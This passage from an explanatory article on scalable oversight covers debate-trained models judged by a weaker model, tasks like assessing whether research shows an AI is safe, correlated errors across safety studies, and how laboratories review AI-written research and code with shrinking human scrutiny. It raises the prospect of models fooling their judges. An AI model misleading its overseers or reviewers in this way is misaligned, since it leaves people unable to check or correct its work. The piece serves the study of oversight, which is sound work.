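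The gap in ability between the judge and the model it judged was also fairly small. The judge could solve 66.7% of the problems itself, eight points below the best debate-trained accuracy. No people acted as judges during training, so the result cannot show whether they would be easier or harder to fool than this judge.

### Tasks without a checkable answer

Researchers can measure whether oversight works in mathematics and code, but it is most needed where nobody knows the right answers. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their main example is deciding whether a body of research shows that a new AI system is safe.

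Dividing up the prime-counting question left a single number that anyone could test. In safety research, the last remaining question might be how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about a different, more capable one, and experts may disagree about that too. Bowkis and colleagues think dividing the task is still useful if people judge the parts more accurately than the whole, but whether they do is an open question.

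Even correct judgements of the parts can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten studies find no sign that a system is dangerous, and each had a 20% chance of missing the danger. If their errors were independent, the chance of all ten missing it would be about one in ten million. If all ten relied on the same mistaken assumption, that chance could be as high as 20%. AI researchers that share training data and methods are likely to share assumptions too. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight methods have no good way to account for this.

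One proposal is to test new methods on tasks that experts can judge but non-experts cannot, much like sandwiching. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training with a small model and judge, then using a more powerful model's verdicts in place of an answer key. This would allow far more tests, but it would miss any mistakes that the powerful model and the judge share.

### What laboratories do now

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented use of these methods in production. It also describes how human review is changing. Anthropic counts Claude as leading a piece of research when it completes most of the task and a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. That definition does not require the person to understand what they approve. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

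The same paper found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code had grown while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. This could partly be because the code was better or because automated tools checked it. One such tool is OpenAI's code reviewer, described earlier, which is similar to the critique methods in these experiments. But companies can use AI reviewers without measuring whether the people who rely on them catch more of the AI's mistakes. Laboratories may also use oversight methods they have not made public.
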